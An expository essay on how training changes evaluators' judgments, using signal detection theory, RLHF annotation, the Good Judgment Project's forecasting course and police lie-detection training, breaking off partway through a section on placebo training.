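# How training and instructions shape the judgments of evaluators

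## What it means to train an evaluator, and how to test the effect

An evaluator is a person or AI model that judges someone else's work, statements or behavior, and whose judgment other people rely on. Examples include jurors, accountants who audit a company's books, managers who rate their staff, and workers who label data for AI companies. Most receive some training before they start, such as a judge's instructions, a workshop, a page of guidelines or feedback on practice cases. The term *evaluator training* covers all of these, and the *instructor* is whoever writes or delivers the material.

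Training can change judgments in different ways that look the same from outside. Suppose a company asks ten people to mark which online comments are abusive, and they disagree about a third of the comments. After the company rewrites its guidelines, they disagree about a tenth. They may have become more accurate at recognizing abuse, or they may only have learned to share the company's idea of it, right or wrong. Nobody can tell which happened from the labels alone.

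### Annotators, red-teamers and auditors

Annotators attach judgments to data, usually for training or testing an AI model. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides this work into labeling (what species is the plant in this photo?), evaluation (which of these two chatbot answers is better?) and production (write a caption for this video). A manager writes the guidelines, picks and trains the annotators, checks their work, and chooses the final label when they disagree.

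Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it fails. With a language model, this mostly means writing prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, then deciding whether each reply counts as a failure. A briefing can therefore affect both which prompts they write and which replies they count as failures.

Auditors check an organization's claims or conduct against a standard and report to people who cannot check for themselves. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts on behalf of investors. An AI auditor may test a model or check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. The organization being audited often pays the auditor or controls what the auditor can see.

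Annotators' judgments have an unusually direct effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for training a language model toward answers that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank several of the model's outputs by some standard, such as how harmful they are. Second, the developers combine the rankings where more than one annotator ranked the same outputs, for instance by majority. Third, they use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any possible output. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

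Combining the rankings removes many of the annotators' independent mistakes but not the ones they share. Suppose one of two answers is better, and three annotators each pick it 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better answer about 78% of the time, and adding annotators would raise that figure. But suppose all three learned from the same guidelines that a longer answer is more thorough. They would all prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one, and adding annotators with the same guidelines would not help. The developers fit the reward model to those preferences, so long wrong answers get high scores, and the last step pushes the language model toward writing them. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, so it still learns the shared mistakes.

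### Accuracy and agreement

*Accuracy* is how closely judgments match a truth established independently of the instructor. *Agreement* is how closely evaluators match one another or the instructor, whether or not any of them are right. Agreement is practical to measure because anyone with two sets of labels for the same items can compute it. Measuring accuracy requires the answers, and Harvey and colleagues point out that a team that had the answer to every item would not need annotators.

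Annotation teams mostly measure agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual reasoning: annotators who agree consistently probably share an understanding of the guidelines and will keep applying them in the same way. That seems a fair inference about how people read the guidelines, but annotators who all understand a bad guideline will agree just as well. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the more modest case that measuring agreement can expose unclear guidelines and categories that annotators use inconsistently, and acknowledges that agreement alone does not prove the labels valid.

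Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Several knew that high agreement need not mean correct labels, but the managers among them mostly pursued it anyway because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it. One researcher's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualized a woman. People in court often interrupt each other, and the coders struggled to decide whether a broken-up exchange was one instance or three. The team switched to a larger unit of text because it expected this to raise agreement. A remark that someone repeated three times now counted once, so the coding lost some of what the team had set out to measure. The researcher conceded that a listener who hears something five times is more affected than one who hears it once.

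Whether training can help depends on why the evaluators disagree. Harvey and colleagues separate five causes: annotators who did not follow the instructions, instructions too vague to settle the answer, data that do not contain the answer, questions whose answers depend on the annotator's values, and annotators who are unsuited to the task (such as an AI model in a study of human preferences). Retraining can help when annotators did not follow the instructions, and if the instructions were vague, they can be rewritten. Instructions cannot recover an answer that is missing from the data, though they can get everyone to guess the same way. When the answer depends on values, more detailed instructions produce agreement by settling whose values count.

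Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose study Harvey and colleagues discuss, found that managers often treated all labels with low agreement as annotators' errors, and rejected many annotators' work without paying for it. An annotator who fears this has good reason to guess what the others will answer.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Even when the correct answers are known, the share an evaluator gets right doesn't show clearly what training did, because it mixes two things that training can change separately. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each case as leaving the evaluator with an impression of some strength, such as how loud a tone seemed, how familiar a word seemed, or how guilty a defendant seemed. The evaluator answers yes if the impression reaches a cutoff and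 no otherwise. Usually only the evaluator has access to the impression, but sometimes it is a recorded number. For example, a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in every child who scores 10 or more on a checklist is using the score as the impression and 10 as the cutoff.

If the evaluator has any ability at all, guilty defendants will on average seem guiltier than innocent ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell the groups apart, and it grows as the overlap shrinks. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the evaluator requires before judging a defendant guilty. An evaluator who lowers the criterion catches more of the guilty but also accuses more of the innocent. To catch more of the guilty and accuse fewer of the innocent, the evaluator has to reduce the overlap, perhaps by attending to better evidence.

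Both quantities come from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of yes answers among the cases where yes is right, and the false alarm rate is the share of yes answers among the cases where yes is wrong. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The measure of sensitivity is d', and a d' of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell the two groups apart. The measure of the criterion is c. It is 0 for an evaluator with no lean either way, positive for one who leans toward no, and negative for one who leans toward yes.

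A change of criterion leaves d' unchanged only if the impressions of guilty and innocent defendants both follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is particularly doubtful. A small difference in d' between two groups of evaluators with very different criteria is therefore weak evidence that one group discriminates better. Researchers can check the assumptions about the curves with graded answers, such as ratings of each defendant from 1 (certainly guilty) to 6 (certainly innocent), but not with yes-or-no answers.

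### A worked example

For example, a factory inspector might check 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones, and flag 60 of the faulty and 20 of the sound. The inspector is right about 140 of the 200 items, or 70%. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, d' is 1.09 and c is about 0.29, which means the inspector leans slightly toward passing items.

The inspector then receives one of three kinds of training. In training A, the inspector learns to tilt each item toward the light, which makes hairline cracks visible. In training B, a manager talks about the cost of shipping faulty goods. In training C, an instructor wrongly teaches that surface scratches are the sign of a fault inside. In fact, half of the faulty items and half of the sound ones have scratches. After training C, the inspector flags every scratched item and nothing else.

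| | Faulty flagged | Sound flagged | Correct | d' | c | Agreement between two such inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 60% |
| After training A (light) | 80 | 10 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 75% |
| After training B (cost) | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 60% |
| After training C (scratches) | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The lesson with the light and the talk about costs both raised the number of faults the inspector caught from 60 to 80. But the talk also doubled the number of sound items flagged and left d' unchanged, so the inspector became no better at telling faulty items from sound ones. A factory owner who counted only the faults caught would think the talk as good as the lesson.

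The share correct stays at 70% after the talk only because half the batch is faulty. In a batch of 1,000 items with 50 faults, the same inspector would judge about 79% of the items correctly before the talk and 61% after it, with no change in their ability to detect faults. A talk of this sort also could not have raised the score to 85%, as tilting items toward the light did. With a d' of 1.09 and an even mix of items, no choice of criterion gives a score above about 71%.

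The last column shows how often two inspectors would agree if they had the same training and, except after the lesson on scratches, made their mistakes independently. Before training, they agree on 60% of items. The useful lesson raises that to 75%, and the useless lesson on scratches raises it to 100%. Someone who judged the training by agreement would pick the lesson on scratches, even though inspectors can no longer tell a faulty item from a sound one after it.

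Inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion rather than tired eyes. The distinction matters because the remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined.

### Three effects of training

Better discrimination, a moved criterion and adoption of the instructor's view are three different effects, and a single course may well have all of them. Nearly everybody wants better discrimination. The other two are harder to judge, since either can be the purpose of the training.

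Whether a shift in the inspector's criterion is an improvement depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the manager's talk reduced the total harm from the errors in the example from 420 units to 240. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the talk raised it from 240 to 420. Measuring the inspector can't show which weighting is right. That depends on the consequences of the errors and on who has the authority to weigh them.

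Sometimes that authority is clear. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction because it treats convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. A judge who explains this to jurors is supposed to shift their criterion, not necessarily improve their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Medicine has a similar case. In 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which puzzled the profession until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different criteria. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to go through all the images once with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. But a company has no right to give its own auditor this kind of instruction, for example by urging the auditor to raise a problem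 only when completely certain.

Signal detection theory has no separate measure for adoption of the instructor's view. An evaluator who adopts the view starts to judge cases by what the instructor would say, and so becomes about as accurate as the instructor. If the instructor knows what faults look like, the evaluator becomes more accurate and d' rises, but d' falls if the instructor mistakes scratches for signs of a fault. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In one of them, annotators extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, so adopting the designers' view is part of the job. Adoption becomes a problem when others treat the evaluator's judgment as independent evidence, as investors do with an auditor's opinion.

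Training that brings judgments closer to an independent standard can be called *calibration*. In *capture*, judgments follow the view or interest of whoever trains, pays or hosts the evaluator, even when the evidence doesn't support it. The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein first developed the theory in the 1950s. Both drew on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission would become more inclined with age to "take the business and railroad view of things" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014).

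Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture narrowly, as something an industry brings about by its own intent and action. Evaluators can drift without anyone intending it, which is closer to what James Kwak, a contributor to their volume, calls cultural capture. In Wallach's summary of Kwak, regulators come to share an industry's view because they identify with its people, defer to their status, or want to avoid conflict with those they meet face to face.

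Carpenter and Moss also complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is the Olney letter, which proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to lean toward the railroads. Similarly, when an auditor sides with a client, the reason may be capture or it may be that the client is right.

### Four tests

The most direct way to separate the effects is to score evaluators against a truth that the instructor did not influence. The factory, for example, can cut the items open to find out which are defective. Researchers can then compute d' and c with and without the training and see which changed. Many studies use a weaker standard, the *gold label*, which is the answer the instructor treats as correct. An evaluator can match gold labels perfectly by adopting the instructor's view, so a high score on them is not evidence against capture.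 Some researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed also said that gold labels will systematically fail to catch problems if they do not represent the concept behind the task. The expert "true scores" in research on performance ratings call for the same caution. However, truth that is independent of the instructor tends to be scarcest where people most need evaluators.

A researcher who does not know the truth about each case may still be able to vary the quality of the evidence. For example, the researcher could give some evaluators a strong file on a suspected fraud and others a weak one, and give half of each group the instruction under study. Without the instruction, 60% might find fraud in the strong file and 20% in the weak one. If the instruction raises these figures to 80% and 40%, it has made people more likely to find fraud whatever the file contains. If the figures become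 80% and 10%, the instruction interacts with the evidence, making people respond more to the difference between a strong file and a weak one. If both become 70%, the evaluators have stopped taking the file into account. Percentages can mislead near the ends of the scale, since a figure of 95% has little room to rise, so it is safer to compare z scores.

Another approach is to change only the content of the training. In *placebo training*, the instructor teaches something made up, with the same confidence and for the same length of time. If evaluators improve as much as they do after the real course, the real course's content did not cause the improvement. They may just have been paying closer attention, a possibility that researchers have tested by teaching people bogus signs of lying. In *reversed instruction*, half of the inspectors learn that scratches are a sign of faults, and the other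 half learn that they are a sign of soundness. At least one of these lessons must be wrong. If both groups follow their lesson to the same extent, the instructor is determining the verdicts rather than the items themselves.

Finally, researchers can look at the cases the instructor got wrong. Suppose the instructor is right about 90 cases in 100. An evaluator who copies the instructor scores 90, and so does an independent evaluator who is equally accurate. On the ten cases the instructor got wrong, the copyist gets none right, while the independent evaluator should get about nine right if their mistakes are unrelated to the instructor's. In practice, some cases are hard for everyone, so an evaluator can miss several of the ten without copying anybody. Researchers therefore need untrained evaluators to judge the same ten cases. If the untrained evaluators get six right on average and the trained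 ones get two, the trained evaluators have learned the instructor's mistakes.

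## Forecasters trained to give probabilities

Forecasting is a convenient way to test an instructor because the correct answer becomes known on a set date and the instructor can't influence it. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a president will leave office by December, anyone can check in December whether the president has left.

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its forecasters, randomly assigning some of them to take a short course.

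### The forecasters and the course

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. The volunteers came through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Most were American men, and nearly two thirds had done some postgraduate study. They were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), so the results may not carry over to people with less schooling.

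A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could pick which to answer and change their probabilities until a question closed. The project paid them $150 or $250 a season for answering enough questions, regardless of their accuracy, and posted rankings of the best scores.

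In the first season, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to no training, probability training or scenario training. They also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, alone while seeing others' forecasts, or in teams.

The probability course took about 45 minutes. It mainly taught forecasters to start with a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and find the base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to extend past trends for quantities such as prices. It warned them against overconfidence, favoring evidence for what they already believed, and neglecting base rates. Scenario training instead taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

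In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) follow the course through all four seasons. The project merged the two kinds of training in the second season, and in the third it added political science lessons, such as how to work out who holds power and what they want. The researchers designed every version of the course to take an hour or less.

### The Brier score

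The tournament used a scoring rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the forecaster gave each possible outcome and 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives Berlusconi a 90% chance of leaving, and so a 10% chance of staying, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if he leaves and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if he stays. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

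Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.60 by reporting 100%.

A forecaster can do badly by being too sure or by being unable to tell which events will happen, and the average score can be split to separate the two. The two squares are always equal on a yes-or-no question, so it is simpler to count only one, which halves the score. Then

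halved Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

*Calibration error* measures how poorly calibrated a forecaster's probabilities are. Researchers group the events that a forecaster gave the same probability, then square the difference between that probability and the fraction of those events that happened. *Resolution* is the squared difference between the fraction of events in each group that happened and the fraction of all events that happened. It is 0 if the events a forecaster called likely happened just as often as the ones they called unlikely. Both measures are averaged over all the forecasts. *Variability* depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

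For example, suppose three forecasters each judge 20 events, half of which happen. Each forecaster calls ten events likely and ten unlikely. Variability is 0.25 for all three.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | How often those events happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Halved Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Equally informed but more cautious | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
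| Better at telling events apart | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The overconfident forecaster knows something but scores no better than a person who answers 50% every time. The cautious forecaster knows just as much and scores 16% better. A course could therefore produce a respectable gain just by persuading people to be less sure, much as the talk about costs changed the factory inspector's criterion without improving the inspector's ability to detect faults.

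### The size of the gain

Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores, on the full scale from 0 to 2, for forecasters who worked alone:

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

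These figures leave out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. Trained forecasters in the first season attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so the cutoff may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. This is only a slight worry, because Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their first-season analysis and still found a gain.

The benefit of a 45-minute course lasted through a season of eight to ten months. The four-season record does not show that the benefit lasts beyond one season, because the project revised the course each year and returning forecasters stayed in the trained group.

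Working in a team helped more than probability training did. In the last week before questions closed in the first season, people working alone averaged 0.31 without the training and 0.29 with it, while people in teams averaged 0.22 without it and 0.19 with it. Team members were also taught how to explain their forecasts and criticize other people's, so the difference is not purely the effect of working together. In the second season, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into their own teams, and these "superforecasters" averaged 0.07 in the last week. Because they were selected for their performance, their scores show what talented and very hardworking people can do together but don't isolate the effect of the teams.

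Practice seems to have helped when people kept returning to the same question. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who updated their forecasts more often were generally more accurate, but that taking part in an earlier season made no significant difference. In the second season, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average score of 0.39, and in the third the veterans did slightly worse.

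That result is discouraging for feedback, since the veterans had spent a year looking at their scores. Other research is mixed. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback improved probability judgments, while *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites others in which learning the outcome after each judgment did not improve probability calibration. Perhaps the results differ because some successful programs combined instruction with personal feedback on how overconfident each learner had been. Estimating a learner's overconfidence can take 100 or more judgments.

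### Content, effort or caution

The Good Judgment Project had no placebo course, so trained forecasters might simply have tried harder.

Some evidence counts against this. In the fourth season, the trained group reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, not significantly different from the untrained group's 4.1. Trained forecasters did update each question more often (1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 in the first season), but Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit of training remained after they adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts. Chang and colleagues attribute only about a sixth of the first-season gain to more frequent updating. Later versions of the course also told people to update, so some of the extra updating resulted from what the course taught.

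The evidence is less clear about which content mattered. Scenario training and probability training taught fairly different things, yet the gains in the table are almost identical, though Mellers and colleagues, with their larger sample, found probability training somewhat better. Both courses warned about biases and may have made people stop and think. In the fourth season, trained forecasters explaining a forecast could tick which of the course's ten principles they had used. Forecasts were most accurate when forecasters cited comparison classes, and the political principles showed no clear benefit. But forecasters chose when to cite each principle, and comparison classes may be easiest to find for easy questions. Forecasts were very inaccurate when forecasters cited "post-mortem analysis", probably because people conduct post-mortems after getting something wrong.

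Caution explains part of the gain. All the groups in the first two seasons were overconfident, the untrained forecasters more than the trained ones. But if people had only moved every probability toward 50% by the same rule, their resolution would have stayed the same, as it does for the cautious forecaster in the example. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved resolution in both seasons, with stronger statistical evidence than for the improvement in probability calibration.

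To explain the gain, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, fitted a statistical model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They divided errors into bias (a consistent tendency to predict too much or too little change), lack of relevant information, and noise (variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome). Among people who worked alone, less noise accounted for a 6.2% improvement in the Brier score and less bias for 0.8%, while more information accounted for none.

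I would not have guessed this from the syllabus.

The course warned against neglecting base rates, yet trained and untrained forecasters overpredicted change to almost the same degree. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers, for instance by seeing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Steadier numbers can improve resolution without any new information, because forecasters are less often confident about the wrong events. But a habit of exaggerating every probability would also appear partly as noise in this model, so the model cannot fully distinguish steadier forecasts from more cautious ones.

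An experiment from November 2026 isolates caution more cleanly. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 beginners judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They first made 100 judgments and saw the right answer after each. Then they practiced with an AI model that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test alone. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the model's yes-or-no answers.

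Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. All three groups became 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate at identifying which cells were cancerous. The better-calibrated group had mostly learned to sound less certain. This helped beginners who were right about 70% of the time but answered as if they were right far more often. It would presumably have harmed people who were already too cautious.

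A reanalysis of the tournament raises more doubt about the course itself. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined in the second, third or fourth season. A language model scored their written explanations for dozens of patterns of reasoning. The trained forecasters used more statistics, facts and accessible data, as the course had taught them to, but they were practically as accurate as the untrained ones (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations).

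A gain as large as the one Chang and colleagues reported would probably have shown up among 413 people, although the two analyses scored accuracy differently. Chang and colleagues' own results also look weaker for newcomers, whose gains of 10%, 3% and 7% in those seasons were not statistically significant. Returning forecasters gained 13% in the second season and 9% in the third. Perhaps the course works better the second time, or the people it helped were more likely to come back. The average gain in the tournament was probably real, but someone taking the course for the first time cannot count on it.

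The course seems to have worked on questions its designers had not seen. They drew its advice from earlier research on judgment, and the later questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice and Ebola. But nearly all were about whether something would change by a deadline a few months away, so the tournament cannot show whether the course would help a doctor diagnose a patient or a court decide what happened in an old crime.

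### Outcomes as a check on the instructor

The Good Judgment Project wrote the course, wanted to win the tournament and analyzed its own experiments, but forecasters' scores depended on what actually happened. If the course had taught that governments usually fall once protests begin, its graduates would have scored worse than people with no training. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents tournaments as a fair way to find out whose probabilities are more accurate.

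Even people with excellent forecasting records can give advice that lowers accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested forecasting advice as written instructions to AI models on 100 questions. Most of the instructions changed accuracy little. One set, written by superforecasters, told the models to reason with conditional odds and made their forecasts worse. Few people would have rejected this advice without seeing the scores, because it sounds sensible.

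Without knowing the outcomes, people would have to judge a forecaster by the quality of the explanation. Karvetski and colleagues found that human ratings of explanations were strongly correlated with length, but length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. The trained newcomers wrote 42.5 words on average and the untrained ones 29, so a supervisor who read the explanations might well have concluded that the course had worked.

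Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal bad training advice only over many questions and with an untrained group for comparison. One question in 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year.

The best forecasters started from the base rate, about 20%, and lowered their estimates as months passed without an incident. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals 1.31. Lower scores are better, so the trained teams did worse, by about three times the average benefit of training that season. Judging the course by that question alone would have meant rejecting reasonable advice.

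Scores for a whole course are also weak evidence about its individual parts, so instructors can go on teaching a useless principle for years alongside a good one. For scoring to work, someone has to choose questions that will soon have clear answers. An instructor who teaches people to forecast the next fifty years could teach the wrong methods for a whole career before the forecasts can be scored.

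## Police officers trained to detect lies

Detectives usually hold a fairly neutral interview to work out whether a suspect is lying before they decide whether to interrogate. In *On the Psychology of Confessions* (2005), the psychologist Saul Kassin writes that he asked many investigators whether their interrogation methods might make innocent people confess. The most common answer was "No, because I do not interrogate innocent people."

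Detectives often never find out whether they were right, whereas forecasters do when a question closes. Detectives who let a lying suspect go may not hear of the mistake. If they disbelieve an innocent suspect, the interrogation may produce a confession, which looks like proof that they were right. In 1989, five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park, and juries convicted them. Thirteen years later, another man confessed, and DNA tests showed that semen found on the victim was his.

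### The signs that interrogators learn

Many American investigators learn the Reid technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation. John E. Reid and Associates teaches it to thousands of law enforcement professionals a year, according to Levine (2018) in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*. Kassin writes that the Reid manual lists verbal signs of lying (qualified or rehearsed answers), nonverbal signs (looking away, a frozen posture, slouching) and attitudes (anxious, unconcerned or guarded). The company has claimed that training lets investigators tell truth from lies with 85% accuracy. Two researchers who tested more than 13,000 people found only 15 who could consistently reach 80%.

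Since anxiety and lack of concern both count as signs of lying, an innocent suspect may struggle to look innocent. Florida investigators suspected a man named Tom Sawyer of murder because he blushed and seemed embarrassed in an interview. He had an anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat. They interrogated him for 16 hours and got a confession, which a judge later threw out. In another case, detectives suspected 14-year-old Michael Crowe of killing his sister because they thought he showed too little emotion about her death. He also confessed, and prosecutors dropped the charges after the sister's blood turned up on a drifter's clothes.

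People without training are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people, who judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a slight lean toward believing people and a d' of about 0.2, compared with 1.09 for the factory inspector before training.

Part of the problem is that liars and truth-tellers differ little on the signs themselves. Levine lists the differences from a large 2003 review, in standard deviations. Eye contact differed by 0.01 across 32 studies, and shifts in posture by 0.05 across 29. Liars also gave fewer details and sounded less certain, and these differences, at 0.30 each, were the largest among signs studied at least ten times. Even an observer who measured detail perfectly, but used no other sign, would correctly classify only about 56% of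 an even mix of truths and lies.

Instructors can find evidence for almost any sign they want to teach. Levine describes a 2014 analysis in which the signs measured within a single experiment distinguished truths from lies with about 68% accuracy on average. But signs that worked in one experiment tended to fail or even reverse in others.

### Trained students and experienced officers

In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested the Reid training using suspects whose guilt or innocence they knew. They had 16 people each commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or do something similar but innocent. All 16 had an incentive to deny involvement when questioned. The researchers randomly chose some of 40 college students to learn the Reid technique's signs of lying, and then all 40 judged videotapes of the denials.

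The students generally could not tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Trained students were less accurate than untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts. According to Kassin, the training also made them more inclined to judge suspects guilty. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, put the loss of accuracy at 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.30. The training probably reduced accuracy in this experiment, but 40 students are too few to measure the loss precisely.

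The students had taken a condensed course and had never worked as detectives, so Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, looked at professionals. They reanalyzed six earlier studies. Four compared investigators with untrained people, and two tested training. Neither training nor experience was associated with being better at telling truths from lies, but both were associated with judging more people deceptive.

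Meissner and Kassin then showed Kassin and Fong's tapes to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario. Each investigator judged eight suspects, four of them guilty, after hearing that between a quarter and three quarters were lying. The investigators were more confident than students who had judged the tapes, but no more accurate. Investigators with more experience or special training were more likely to think a suspect was lying, but they were no better at detecting lies.

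Kassin and Fong assigned training at random, but researchers can't randomly assign people to police careers. Officers differ from students in age and in their reasons for choosing a career, and suspicious people may be more likely to join the police or sign up for a course on detecting lies. Comparing officers with students therefore can't show that police training caused the officers' suspicion. *Deception Detection Accuracy* describes a dispute over whether professionals are more accurate than novices or only more confident and more inclined to judge that people are lying.

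Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004) describe a 1987 experiment in which Köhnken trained working police officers to detect lies and found them no more accurate than an untrained control group. Köhnken suspected that the officers had too many signs to keep track of at once.

### Telling officers that half the confessions are false

An officer's suspicion may be sensible on the job. If most of the people officers interview are guilty, an officer who expects guilt will usually be right, but will do badly in an experiment where half the suspects are innocent.

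Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested this explanation with confessions. They recorded Massachusetts prison inmates confessing to the crimes they were imprisoned for, then inventing confessions to crimes other inmates had committed. The final tape contained ten inmates, five of them telling the truth. They played it to 61 students and 57 investigators, randomly assigning each person to watch the video or only hear the sound. They later recruited another 21 students and 20 investigators, told them that half the confessions were false, and showed them the video.

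| Group | Correct | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, sound only | 64% | 70% | 42% | 6.3 |
| Investigators, sound only | 55% | 70% | 61% | 7.1 |
| Students, video | 53% | 56% | 50% | 6.2 |
| Investigators, video | 42% | 58% | 74% | 7.7 |
| Students, video, told half were false | 54% | 53% | 46% | 5.7 |
| Investigators, video, told half were false | 49% | 50% | 53% | 7.0 |

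Investigators believed about as many of the true confessions as students did, but many more of the false ones. This suggests that officers are biased toward seeing guilt rather than toward seeing lies. Either bias would lead them to disbelieve denials, but only a bias toward guilt would lead them to believe more confessions.

Among investigators who watched the video, those who were told that half the confessions were false showed almost no bias toward guilt. Their response bias (c) was about 0, compared with −0.4 for those who weren't told. They judged 49% of the confessions correctly, compared with 42% for the other group, but neither figure differs reliably from chance. They were also still more confident than the students. The researchers didn't randomize who received this instruction, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

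More confident people were not better judges, and in the first sample they were slightly less accurate on average (a correlation of −0.23). Investigators with special training in detecting lies or interrogation believed more of the false confessions than other investigators did, and were not significantly more accurate.

The randomized comparison of sound with video gives more reason to doubt the value of teaching people to read posture and gaze. People who only heard the confessions got 59% right, while those who also saw the inmates got 48%. With only ten inmates on the tape, a few honest-looking liars could have produced much of this difference. Still, Santarcangelo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people told to attend to words or tone of voice did better than those told to attend to visual signs.

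Kassin reports mixed results for lies with high stakes. Police instructors might expect these lies to be easier to detect, because a real suspect has more to fear than a student or inmate in an experiment. In one study, police judged high-stakes statements with moderate accuracy, but the researchers did not test any civilians on the same tapes. In another study, which used a mock crime, officers who questioned people themselves were no more accurate than officers who watched the recordings.

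### Placebo training

In 2005 Levine and colleagues added a placebo course to the usual comparison, to check whether trainees improve only because they listen more closely. One group learned four signs that earlier research had linked to lying, another learned four that research had found unrelated to lying, and the third had no training.

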